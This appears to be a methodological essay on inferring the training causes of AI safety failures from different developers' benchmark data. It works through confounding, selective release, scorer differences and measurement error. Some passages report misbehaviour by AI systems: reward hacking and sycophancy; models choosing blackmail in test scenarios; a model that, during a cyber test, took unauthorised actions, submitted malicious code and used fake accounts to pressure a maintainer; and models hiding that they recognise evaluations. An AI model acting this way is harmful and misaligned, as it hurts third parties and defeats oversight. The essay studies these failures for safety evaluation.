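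The assumption of non-Gaussian noise is easier to accept, since rates that cluster near 0% or 100% don't follow a bell curve. But the noise also has to be independent of the causes. On a test with 200 independent prompts, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point when the true rate is 2%, and 3.5 points when it is 50%. If reinforcement learning raises reward hacking from 2% to 50%, the scatter in measured reward hacking grows with S. A method that tests for constant scatter could then reject the correct direction, and CAM-UV might report a hidden path that doesn't exist.

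Thresholds are another problem because they weaken correlations. An answer counts as a failure only if it crosses some line, and a developer may also reduce a whole test to pass or fail. Suppose A recorded only whether each model's reward hacking was above the median. If the underlying scores were bell-shaped, R's correlation with S would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40, and with F from 0.56 to about 0.45. Reward hacking and sycophancy would then have nearly the same correlation with S, so those correlations would no longer show which comes first. R would also stop screening off S from F, because 0.40 × 0.45 is 0.18, while the correlation of S with F would still be 0.28. Random noise in a test also weakens correlations and can reverse the inferred order.

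The structural causal marginal problem suits pass/fail results because Gresele and colleagues work with categorical variables. They suggest thresholds as one way to handle continuous variables. The choice of threshold could affect the answer, though, since a data source might raise many models' failure rates above 5% but none above 50%.

*Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* prefers methods based on independence tests for medical data with missing values, different types of variables and non-linear relations. Safety data have all three features. The simple correlation formula can't handle them, so an analyst would still need independence tests that can.

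Inferring the order of the two failures doesn't strictly require linearity, though the figure of 0.80 does. By the data-processing inequality, a later variable in a chain can't contain more information about the starting point than an earlier one. A and B could therefore replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of their relationship. If reward hacking has more mutual information with S than sycophancy does, sycophancy can't come first. Converting the rates to log-odds or any other one-to-one scale wouldn't change the result. But the recorded rates would still have to produce both screens, and estimating mutual information usually takes more data than estimating a correlation.

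## What if developers train differently and do not say how?

The methods so far assume that A's and B's models come from the same causal system, and in the running example the undisclosed training factor U affects none of the test results. Real developers train differently and, as Wan and colleagues found, disclose little about how they train. If U does affect failures, the consequences depend largely on whether U varies among a developer's own models.

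### When U is the same for all of a developer's models

Suppose that A always takes 30% of its training text from a certain source and B always takes 10%. A's models comply with 12% of harmful requests and B's with 4%. If effects simply add up, then

```
F_A − F_B = β × (U_A − U_B) + D
   12 − 4 = β × 20 + D
```

where β is the effect of one percentage point of U, and D is the combined effect of everything else that differs between the companies. This is one equation with two unknowns, so any value of D fits if β is (8 − D)/20:

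| Effect of everything else (D) | Effect of the difference in U | A's failure rate if it adopted B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8 points | 4% |
| 8 points | 0 points | 12% |
| −3 points | 11 points | 1% |
| 12 points | −4 points | 16% |

Testing more models would make the figures of 12% and 4% more precise but would not change the equation. If both companies published their shares, everyone would know the 20 in the equation, but still not D. A third developer would add a second equation but usually also another unknown, because it would differ from A and B in its own ways.

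*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) describes an experiment with the same flaw. A coin flip decides which plants get sugar dissolved in water, and the other plants get nothing. The treated plants grow faster, and a researcher who records only the sugar concludes that sugar makes plants grow. Randomisation doesn't prevent this mistake, because the plants that get sugar always get water too. In A and B's case, U likewise always comes with the rest of each company's practices.

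A and B can still narrow the answer if they can put a limit on D. If they are confident that everything else contributes at most 3 points in either direction, U must contribute between 5 and 11 points to the 8-point gap, so A would benefit from reducing its share. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for effects that the data don't identify. But setting the 3-point limit requires knowing how the companies train, which they keep secret.

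A constant U is less of a problem within one company's table, because something that never varies among A's models can't make two of A's columns rise and fall together. If U only shifts the failure rates up or down, A will still find that reward hacking (R) screens off reinforcement learning (S) from harmful compliance (F), and B will still find that sycophancy (Y) does. The argument that R and Y must be related therefore still holds.

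The results can mislead if U changes which failure causes which. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car, where the engine drives the wheels when going uphill but the wheels drive the engine when going downhill. If reward hacking led to sycophancy in A's models and the reverse happened in B's, both companies would still find their screens. ION would return the same two orders as before, without showing that each was right for only one company. The correlation argument that put reward hacking first would combine numbers from two different chains, so its answer would be meaningless.

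### When U varies but nobody records it

Now suppose that A changes the share of text from one model to the next without recording it, and that the source raises both reward hacking and harmful compliance. Reward hacking is then a collider between S and U, so it no longer screens off S from F. With every variable on a standard scale, one such system is:

```
R = 0.5·S + 0.5·U + noise
F = 0.4·R + 0.4·U + noise

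r_SR = 0.50    r_RF = 0.60    r_SF = 0.20

S and F with R held fixed:
  (0.20 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.36)) = −0.14
```

Reinforcement learning now seems to directly reduce harmful compliance, although its only actual effect is to increase harmful compliance through reward hacking. The PAG for A's table would join all three pairs of variables with o–o edges. That graph is correct, but A can infer from it only that a hidden common cause might exist.

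In another set of models, a second recorded training factor might expose a hidden common cause through the four-variable pattern that Glymour and colleagues describe. The PAG would then show that something unrecorded affects both failures, but not what it is. It might be a data source, a change in the program that scores answers, or a new base model.

A could search its internal records for the cause by holding one column fixed at a time and checking whether R and F become unrelated. But a column that only correlates with the cause can be mistaken for it. Suppose U correlates at 0.6 with R and 0.5 with F and is the only link between them, so that R and F correlate at 0.30. If the release date correlates at 0.8 with U and has no effect of its own, holding the date fixed reduces that correlation to 0.13. The date would seem to explain more than half of the relation, but changing it would not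 affect R or F. An outside researcher usually can't begin this search because the candidate columns are private.

### Pooling models from different developers

A and B both record S and F, so it's tempting to put all their models in one table and fit a line. Suppose each has two models, with S in thousands of training steps and F in per cent:

| Developer | S | F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
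| B | 40 | 18 |
| B | 50 | 16 |

Within each company, ten thousand more steps go with a failure rate 2 points lower, a slope of −0.20. For the pooled table, the averages are 30 and 14, and the slope is

```
[(−20)(−2) + (−10)(−4) + (10)(4) + (20)(2)] / (20² + 10² + 10² + 20²)
  = 160 / 1000
  = +0.16
```

The sign has reversed, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within the companies (−0.20) and the slope between their averages, which is (17 − 11)/(45 − 15) = +0.20. Since 90% of the variation in S is between the companies, the slope between their averages gets 90% of the weight, and the pooled slope is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.20 = +0.16. Adding more models with the same pattern would only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong slope.

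If A raised S from 20 to 50, the pooled slope predicts that its failure rate would rise by 4.8 points, while A's own slope predicts a fall of 6 points. The lines within the companies are F = 14 − 0.2·S for A and F = 26 − 0.2·S for B, so at equal S, B's models fail 12 points more often. U might be the reason, or anything else that distinguishes B from A. The raw averages differ by only 6 points because B's extra reinforcement learning offsets half of this gap.

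Even the slope of −0.20 is a causal effect only if nothing else changes with S within each company. If A adds refusal training whenever it adds reinforcement learning, the slope combines the effects of both.

IOD avoids the reversal because it tests each company's models separately, so the gap between the companies doesn't affect the result. Jin and colleagues found that ignoring such gaps made estimates less accurate in their leaderboard of open models. They hid some scores of models adapted from the base model Qwen2.5-14B, then estimated the hidden scores more accurately from the 332 models in that family than from all 4,576 on the leaderboard.

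### Models and results that stay private

Developers train many more models than they release. If they use test results to decide which ones to release, the released models can show a relation that doesn't exist among all the trained ones.

Suppose developer A trains 100 models with little reinforcement learning and 100 with a lot, and 40 in each group have a high failure rate. Reinforcement learning has no effect on the failure, but it makes models more capable, so 75 of the heavily trained models are capable, compared with 25 of the others. Within each group, capability and failure are unrelated. Developer A releases every capable model, but releases a less capable one only if its failure rate is low.

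| | Little reinforcement learning | A lot of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 100 | 100 |
| With a high failure rate | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Released models | 70 | 90 |
| With a high failure rate | 10 (14%) | 30 (33%) |

An outsider who sees only the released models would conclude that reinforcement learning more than doubles the risk of a high failure rate. Release is a collider:

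```
S → capability → release ← F
```

Looking only at released models controls for the collider, which creates a relation between S and F. If capability is public, comparing equally capable models removes this relation, since in both groups 40% of the capable released models have a high failure rate and none of the less capable ones do. This works because S affects the release decision only through capability, and an outsider would have to know that.

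*Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) gives general conditions for correcting such a bias. If entry into the data depends only on the treatment (here, reinforcement learning) and there are no hidden common causes, the effect can be estimated correctly from the models in the data. If entry depends directly on both treatment and outcome, no method can recover the effect without stronger assumptions. Data on the whole population sometimes help, as census data can correct an unrepresentative survey. A's internal list of all its trained models, with their training factors, could serve as such a census.

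They also note that an odds ratio can stay the same when a difference in rates changes. Suppose 20% of the models with little reinforcement learning and 50% of those with a lot had high failure rates, and A released all the safer models but only a fifth of the others, regardless of S. For every 100 models trained in each group, A would release 84 from the first, 4 of them (5%) with high failure rates, and 60 from the second, 10 of them (17%) with high failure rates. The difference would shrink from 30 percentage points to 12, but the odds of a high failure rate would still be four times as high in the second group.

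Selection can also distort a single score. Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, tests them on the same 200 requests, and publishes only the lowest result. If chance affects each variant independently, the published rate will average about 6.7%. The bias is smaller if the variants tend to fail on the same requests. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that the results of related models correlate, but how strongly depends on the scoring. For one family, the correlation was 0.90 on pooled results and 0.556 on a composite score. If chance errors had these correlations, the published rate would average about 9.0% or 7.8%, respectively. The paper assumes a correlation among hidden variants because it can't be determined from public model families.

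Reporting only favourable test results causes a similar problem. If B published sycophancy rates only for its less sycophantic models, whether a model's rate was missing would depend on the rate itself, and the correlations in B's table would no longer describe all of B's models.

A hidden common cause and a selective release policy can produce the same patterns in a single dataset. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) reports that data from several settings can sometimes distinguish them, based on which variables' distributions, given their recorded causes, change between settings. Suppose a company starts to release only models with low F in the chain S → R → Y → F. Among released models, this changes the distributions of F given Y, Y given R, R given S, and S itself. If the company instead changes a hidden factor that directly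 affects only R and F, only the distributions of R given S and F given Y change.

Their algorithm, STRUBI, divides the number of variables that shift together by the total number of those variables and their ancestors. Here the ratio is 4/4 for selection and 2/4 for the hidden common cause. STRUBI reports selection if the ratio is at least 0.6. Nanavati and colleagues found that it worked well on simulated data and classified both kinds of bias correctly in a study of cell signalling.

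The method needs a causal graph, several settings, and changes that are rare and independent of each other. With two AI companies, there is only one comparison, and nearly everything may differ between them. If all four variables shifted because A and B train differently throughout, STRUBI could incorrectly attribute the shifts to selective release.

### The developer as a variable

Joint Causal Inference, a framework by Mooij and colleagues, keeps the pooled table but adds context variables, which record the setting each row comes from. For developers A and B, this is one extra column, C, with the developer's name. The analyst then runs an ordinary causal discovery algorithm, such as FCI, on the whole table, with the constraint that no test result can cause C. In the pooling example, holding C fixed recovers the slope of −0.20.

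The extra column also adds information. In a randomised trial, everyone in one group gets the treatment and nobody in the other does, so only a comparison between the groups can show an effect. Methods that test for independence only within each dataset, such as IOD, could not detect the effect if each group were a separate dataset.

C can sometimes be used to identify a cause. Suppose that B does more reinforcement learning than A, that S and F are related, and that models with equal S have the same failure rates at both companies. Then, under faithfulness, S causes F and the two have no hidden common cause. If U affected both S and F, S would be a collider between C and U, and the companies' failure rates would differ at equal S. Mooij and colleagues use a similar argument about violent computer games and aggression, where one context variable is a government ban on some games.

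In the pooling example, the failure rates at equal S differ by 12 points, so this argument doesn't apply. The analysis would connect C to F, meaning that something about the companies other than S matters, but it would not identify U.

How much an analyst can conclude depends on what they assume about C:

| Assumption | Does it hold for A and B? |
|---|---|
| One causal model describes all the settings | Uncertain, since U might change which failure causes which |
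| No test result affects C | Yes for the company's name; not for a version of its training recipe that it adopted because of earlier results |
| C and the test results have no hidden common cause | Doubtful, for example if B's models are all newer than A's |

Mooij and colleagues warn against assuming that a context label marks only the difference the researcher has in mind. In an experiment on immune cells, each batch received a different chemical, but the batches may also have been handled by different people or at different times of day. AI developers differ from one another in far more ways than batches of cells do.

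Another obstacle is that only A records reward hacking (R) and only B records sycophancy (Y), so C has the same value in every row that contains R, and likewise in every row that contains Y. The analyst can relate C to S and F but not to R or Y. Joint Causal Inference therefore adds no information about the order of R and Y unless A or B also runs the other's test.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) take a related approach in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They assume that a model based on an outcome's true causes keeps working when conditions change, while other models may not. They try different sets of predictors and keep every set that predicts equally well in all settings. With high probability, the true set of causes is among the sets they keep.

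The pooling example has only two sets of predictors to try. With no predictors, the companies' average failure rates are 11% and 17%. With S as the predictor, the companies' lines are 12 points apart. Neither set passes, so A and B learn that they have left out something that affects harmful compliance. If they added U as 0 for A and 1 for B, the equation F = 14 − 0.2·S + 12·U would fit every row, but so would an equation with any other variable that is 0 for one company and 1 for the other.

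The approach also assumes that nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) states the general condition that the distribution of an effect given its causes stays the same in every setting, unless the effect is the target of an intervention. Refusal training intervenes directly on harmful compliance. If A and B train refusals differently and don't record the difference, the test could reject the true causes among the recorded variables.

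### Applying one developer's result to another

Suppose A has measured the effect of extra reinforcement learning in an experiment, and B wants to know what to expect for its own models. Bareinboim and Pearl call this problem transportability. Let the extra training raise harmful compliance by 10 points in small models and 2 points in large ones. If 80% of A's models are small, the average effect at A is 8.4 points. If only 25% of B's are small, and size is the only relevant difference between the companies, then B should reweight the effects:

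```
effect at B = Σ (effect at size z in A's experiment) × (share of B's models with size z)
            = 10 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75
            = 4.0 points
```

The theory covers far more complicated cases. The analyst draws a causal graph and marks each variable that is determined differently in the two populations. An algorithm then either derives a formula for combining the data or shows that no amount of data of the given kinds would be enough. Several developers' limited experiments can sometimes together answer a question that no smaller group of them could. Simply averaging the developers' results would lose this advantage.

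But the algorithm needs the graph as input, and A and B don't have one. They also don't know where to put the marks. Bareinboim and Pearl write that there is no justification for transferring a result between two populations if nobody knows what they have in common and how they differ. If an undisclosed U affected F directly, F would need a mark, and A's experiment might then provide little evidence about B.

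Large amounts of unrandomised data can't make up for undisclosed differences in training. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to compare language models from records of their use. People who choose one model may also judge answers differently from those who choose another. They therefore combine the records with a small randomised experiment and a simulator that reruns the models on stored inputs. The experiment and the simulator are enough to identify how good each model is, and the records only make the estimates more precise.

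### Abilities of open models

Jin and colleagues' 2025 study is probably the closest that anyone has come to using differences in training to learn about causes from benchmark results. They treated the base model as a kind of context variable, and used the differences between base models as evidence rather than just removing them. Their analysis starts from four assumptions:

- A few hidden abilities determine the six benchmark scores, through linear relations that are the same for every base model.
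- The abilities affect each other linearly, and the arrows are the same for every base model, though their strengths may differ.
- Each ability also has its own source of variation, and these sources are non-Gaussian and roughly independent.
- The analyst knows each model's base model.

They applied independent component analysis to the models from each base model separately, to recover the sources of variation. They then looked for a single set of abilities that could explain the sources for all the base models. In this set, the first ability depends on one source, the second depends on the first ability and another source, and so on. One base model would leave many possible sets. Requiring the same abilities to work for several base models, in which these dependencies differ in strength, rules out most of them.

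The data supported the assumptions for only some base models. Of the eight most common, only five had similar patterns of scores, and the fit was best when Jin and colleagues dropped one of those five. They based the final chain, from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematics, on the remaining four, which are two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. They limit their causal conclusions to these four models and found that the fitted relations could work poorly for others.

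The names of the abilities are also partly the researchers' choice. Even with perfect data, the method determines each ability only up to a mixture with the ones before it, so they chose the mixtures that best matched particular benchmarks, such as IFEval for instruction-following.

They also tried an intervention, training base models directly on IFEval to see whether mathematics improved:

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
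|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B (not one of the four) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Jin and colleagues see the results as support for the arrow from instruction-following to mathematics. The Qwen models fit it, and the inferred arrow was stronger for Qwen than for Llama. But the support is limited because Llama-3-8B had the larger gain on IFEval and no gain in mathematics. Training on the test itself may also raise the score more than it improves the underlying ability.

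Outsiders lack nearly everything this analysis needs for closed models. Hundreds of people and companies have adapted the same open base models and submitted the resulting models to one leaderboard, which ran the same six tests on all of them. A closed developer runs its own tests and releases only a few versions of each base model, often without saying which versions share a base model. For GPT-6 Astra, which has a new base model, a public table might contain only a row or two. OpenAI could have many more rows if it tested intermediate and experimental versions.

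Better documentation of training would help, but it would not be enough to establish causes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) collects design decisions for open models released between 2019 and 2024, including their architecture and the composition of their training data. On all 12 benchmarks, these details together predicted performance better than measures of scale alone. But developers chose these details in combination, so a data source that predicts good results may just be common among developers who do other things well.

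No published analysis appears to apply these methods across developers to find the training causes of safety failures. Frauen and colleagues argue that causal methods are underused throughout language-model development. The nearest counterpart to Jin and colleagues' study is probably that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose eight safety benchmarks fall into three groups. One measures how strictly models refuse, another how they handle harm that depends on context, and the third how truthful they are. Strictness correlates at 0.65 with the handling of contextual harm and at only 0.01 with truthfulness. The first correlation could mean that one tendency causes the other, or that developers who train hard for one also train hard for the other. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to know at least the developer and base model of each of the 134 models, and preferably how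 much safety training each had received.

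## Do tests with the same name measure the same thing?

A's and B's tables are supposed to meet in one column, harmful compliance (F). Suppose instead that the companies run different tests under that name, so that A records F_A and B records F_B, and that the true graph is:

```
S → R → F_A
S → Y → F_B
```

If the arrows have the right strengths, both tables look exactly as they do in the running example. Reward hacking (R) screens off reinforcement learning (S) from A's compliance score, sycophancy (Y) screens off S from B's, and S correlates at 0.28 with each score. A and B would again conclude that R and Y lie on one chain and correlate at 0.80. But R and Y would correlate at only 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and removing reward hacking would leave sycophancy unchanged.

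A and B could run both compliance tests on some of the same models, but even fairly good agreement between the scores would not show that the tests measure the same thing. In this graph the two scores correlate at 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08. If refusal training also affected both scores, but nothing else in the graph, they could correlate as highly as 0.67 without either company's table changing.

### Prompts and scorers

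A test of harmful compliance consists of a set of prompts and a scorer that decides which responses are unsafe. The scorer is usually another language model with instructions and a threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effects of the two parts. They took five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, and had 13 open models, including three modified to stop refusing, answer every prompt once. All five scorers then judged every response, so differences between scorers can't come from the models.

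For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | any real answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | a specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | at least 4 out of 5 for compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
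| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | about 12% |

Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. Scorers had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference only suggestive because their sample is small.

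A stricter scorer does limited damage to a causal analysis if it lowers every rate but keeps the models in the same order, because rank correlations within one company's table stay the same. It does more damage to comparisons between companies, because the scorer becomes one of the unknown differences between them.

Changes in the order of the models do affect correlations. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but those in the middle did not, and the rank of one model trained for finance varied by nine places. Models from companies that all do safety training are probably more alike than these 13, so their order may be even less stable.

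Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether the name of a harm category means the same thing in different benchmarks. If it does, two benchmarks' scores for fraud should agree more closely than one benchmark's scores for fraud and for other harms. They compared the average rank correlations:

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
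| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, three of them by less than 0.01. The check is exploratory, because the researchers matched categories by label, and prompts with the same label may differ. Still, A and B would have some basis for treating their two fraud scores as one variable, but very little for treating their two privacy scores that way.

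*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tests 53 models on 56 benchmarks and finds that safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlate only weakly. Some benchmarks correlate more strongly with those that share their format than with those that share their concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias test for recent commercial models, so a column labelled "bias" may mostly measure reasoning.

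Five of the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied are meant to measure refusal of harmful requests. Three of these five form a group, but AdvBench is grouped with a test of context-dependent harm, and Do-Not-Answer with a test of truthfulness. The scoring method may partly explain AdvBench's grouping, because AdvBench and the context-dependent test are the only two of the eight scored by searching responses for set phrases.

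### One set of questions in two formats

B's sycophancy column has similar problems. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same 70 sycophancy questions in two formats. In one, the model chose from a list of answers, and in the other it wrote its own. The percentages of answers that were not sycophantic were:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
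| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

The least sycophantic model differs between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and scores on the two formats correlate at 0.71. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

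The main experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that add steps around a model. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate calls to the model. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This scaffold usually dropped the answer options from the separate calls, so it changed the question as well as adding steps.

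Gringras also estimated a generalisability coefficient, which measures how well differences between the models' average safety scores would hold up on other tests and scaffolds of the same kind. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval, from the October 2026 revision, is too wide to show whether generalisability is low or high, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the work as finding it near zero. The four benchmarks also cover four different properties: bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals. A model could differ on these even if every test were perfect, so the low estimate is a better argument against a single safety score than against any one test.

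The number of attempts also affects the result. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that organisations differ in their judges, their procedures and how many attempts they allow an attacker. Gray Swan's prompt injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a company that allowed only one would have reported about 0.6%.

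### Noise in the running example

Even if A and B use identical tests, random error can mislead them. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose models' true failure rates average about 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If chance in a model's answers is the only source of error, a test's reliability is about 0.85 with 200 independent prompts and about 0.58 with 50.

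Random error multiplies a test's correlations with everything else by the square root of its reliability. If B's sycophancy test has a reliability of 0.6 and the other measurements are perfect, the correlations become:

```
              with S                    with F
R             0.50                      0.56
Y, true       0.40                      0.70
Y, measured   0.40 × √0.6 = 0.31        0.70 × √0.6 = 0.54
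```

A and B had inferred that reward hacking comes first partly because it correlated less strongly with harmful compliance than sycophancy did. Reward hacking now has the stronger correlation, so a comparison based on F puts sycophancy first. This reversal happens whenever the reliability of Y's test is below 0.64, the square of the true correlation between R and Y.

The correlations with S still point to the original order, so a careful analyst would notice a conflict. The measured sycophancy score also no longer screens off S from F, since controlling for it leaves a correlation of about 0.14. A and B would detect the problem with unlimited data, but with a few dozen models they might well miss it, and the order they inferred would then depend on which comparison they happened to make.

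A smaller error is enough to spoil A's screen. If the reward hacking test has a reliability of 0.8, then

```
r_SR = 0.50 × √0.8 = 0.447        r_RF = 0.56 × √0.8 = 0.501

S and F with measured R held fixed:
  (0.28 − 0.447 × 0.501) / √((1 − 0.447²)(1 − 0.501²)) ≈ 0.07
```

Some of the influence of reinforcement learning passes through the part of reward hacking that the test missed. An analyst with data on very many models would detect the remaining 0.07 and wrongly add a direct arrow from S to F. This mistake becomes more likely with more models and less likely with more prompts per model.

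If B knows its test's reliability, it can divide the measured correlation by the square root of that reliability and recover 0.54 / √0.6 ≈ 0.70. B can estimate the reliability by comparing two halves of the test, but this accounts only for chance variation in the answers. Two halves of a multiple-choice sycophancy test could agree perfectly and still rank the models differently from an open-ended test.

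### General capability

Although error in individual tests weakens the correlations between them, tests can also correlate because they share an influence, possibly general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) summarised chat models' results on 12 ability benchmarks as a single capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variation between models. They then compared this score with results on safety benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench, which developers used to measure alignment with human preferences. They warned that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

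Later results are more mixed, including the near-zero correlation in *PropensityBench*. Wang and colleagues found that the link between general knowledge and safety scores can depend on how one scores a test. In R-Judge, for example, models pick out unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. General knowledge correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that models correctly called safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 among their first nine models. On another test, more knowledgeable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour.

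A test's results can also correlate with capability for reasons other than capability itself. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, and attacks succeeded less often where general language ability was higher (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation therefore reflected overall differences between models and between languages, which may have many causes.

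If capability affects both reward hacking and harmful compliance, it acts like the undisclosed factor U in the earlier example and can break A's screen in the same way. But both companies measure capability, unlike U, because they run many of the same public ability tests. They could add a capability score to their shared variables and hold it fixed.

Controlling for capability works only as well as the score measures it. Suppose that two failures each correlate at 0.6 with capability and have no other link, so that they correlate at 0.36 with each other. Holding a perfect capability score fixed would reduce that correlation to zero, but a score with a reliability of 0.8 would leave about 0.10. Holding capability fixed can also hide part of the effect that A wants to know about, if reinforcement learning makes models more capable and more capable models find more ways to game their scores.

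### Awareness of being tested

A model's recognition that it is being tested may also affect several tests at once. Suppose a model would comply with 20% of harmful requests in ordinary use but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of the test requests, its recorded rate is 20% × 0.7 = 14%. If further training raises recognition to 60%, the recorded rate falls to 8%. The training would seem to reduce harmful compliance, although the rate in ordinary use would still be 20%. Recognition could also lower the recorded rates of reward hacking and sycophancy, so all three could fall together without any of them causing another.

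Recognition doesn't always make behaviour look better. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network, but the model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

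*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the task. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Treating the situation as a test could therefore have made it more likely to attack. But the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the stated belief may have been an excuse rather than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

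XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Comparing the models' attack rates can't separate these explanations, because both training and test awareness changed from one model to the next. A and B face the same kind of identification problem.

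To treat evaluation awareness as a variable, an analyst would need to measure it, and what models write about it is a poor guide. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An analyst who relied on disclosure would have concluded that awareness had fallen when it had risen. Anthropic's readings from inside the model avoid this problem, but cheema points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Other companies' awareness scores would also have to measure the same thing before A and B could share an awareness column.

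### Linking scores through common items

Educational testers have long compared students who sat different versions of an exam. They link the versions through anchors, which are either questions that appear in both or people who take both. The usual basis is item response theory, which models each answer as depending on the test-taker and the question. In a simple version for harmful requests,

```
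log-odds that model m complies with request j = θ_m − b_j
```

where θ is the model's tendency to comply and b is how strongly the request tends to meet with refusal.

Suppose A's and B's tests share 100 requests, all equally hard. A's model complies with 50 of them and B's with 27, which puts B's model one unit lower on the log-odds scale. A's model complies with 12% of the requests that only A uses, for log-odds of about −2. B has never run these requests, but its model's log-odds on them should also be one unit lower, at about −3, or about 5% compliance. A and B can now compare the two models as if both had been run on A's test.

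The calculation assumes that the shared requests are equally hard for both companies' models, apart from the difference in θ. If B had trained its model to refuse those particular requests, so that it complied with only 10 of them, the calculation would predict a rate of 1.5% on A's other requests, even though the model's real behaviour on those other requests might not have changed. Both companies must also use the same scorer and settings for the shared requests.

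Linking also assumes that the tests measure a single tendency. This may be roughly true within one test. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that one factor dominated refusals across very different harms in a multilingual set of jailbreaks. But a single factor fitted badly across the eight safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

Researchers already link ability benchmarks in this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a 150. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 of the same models using a different collection of benchmark results and got a rank correlation of 0.84 with the index. This agreement makes such an index a reasonable candidate for the capability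 column that A and B would want to hold fixed.

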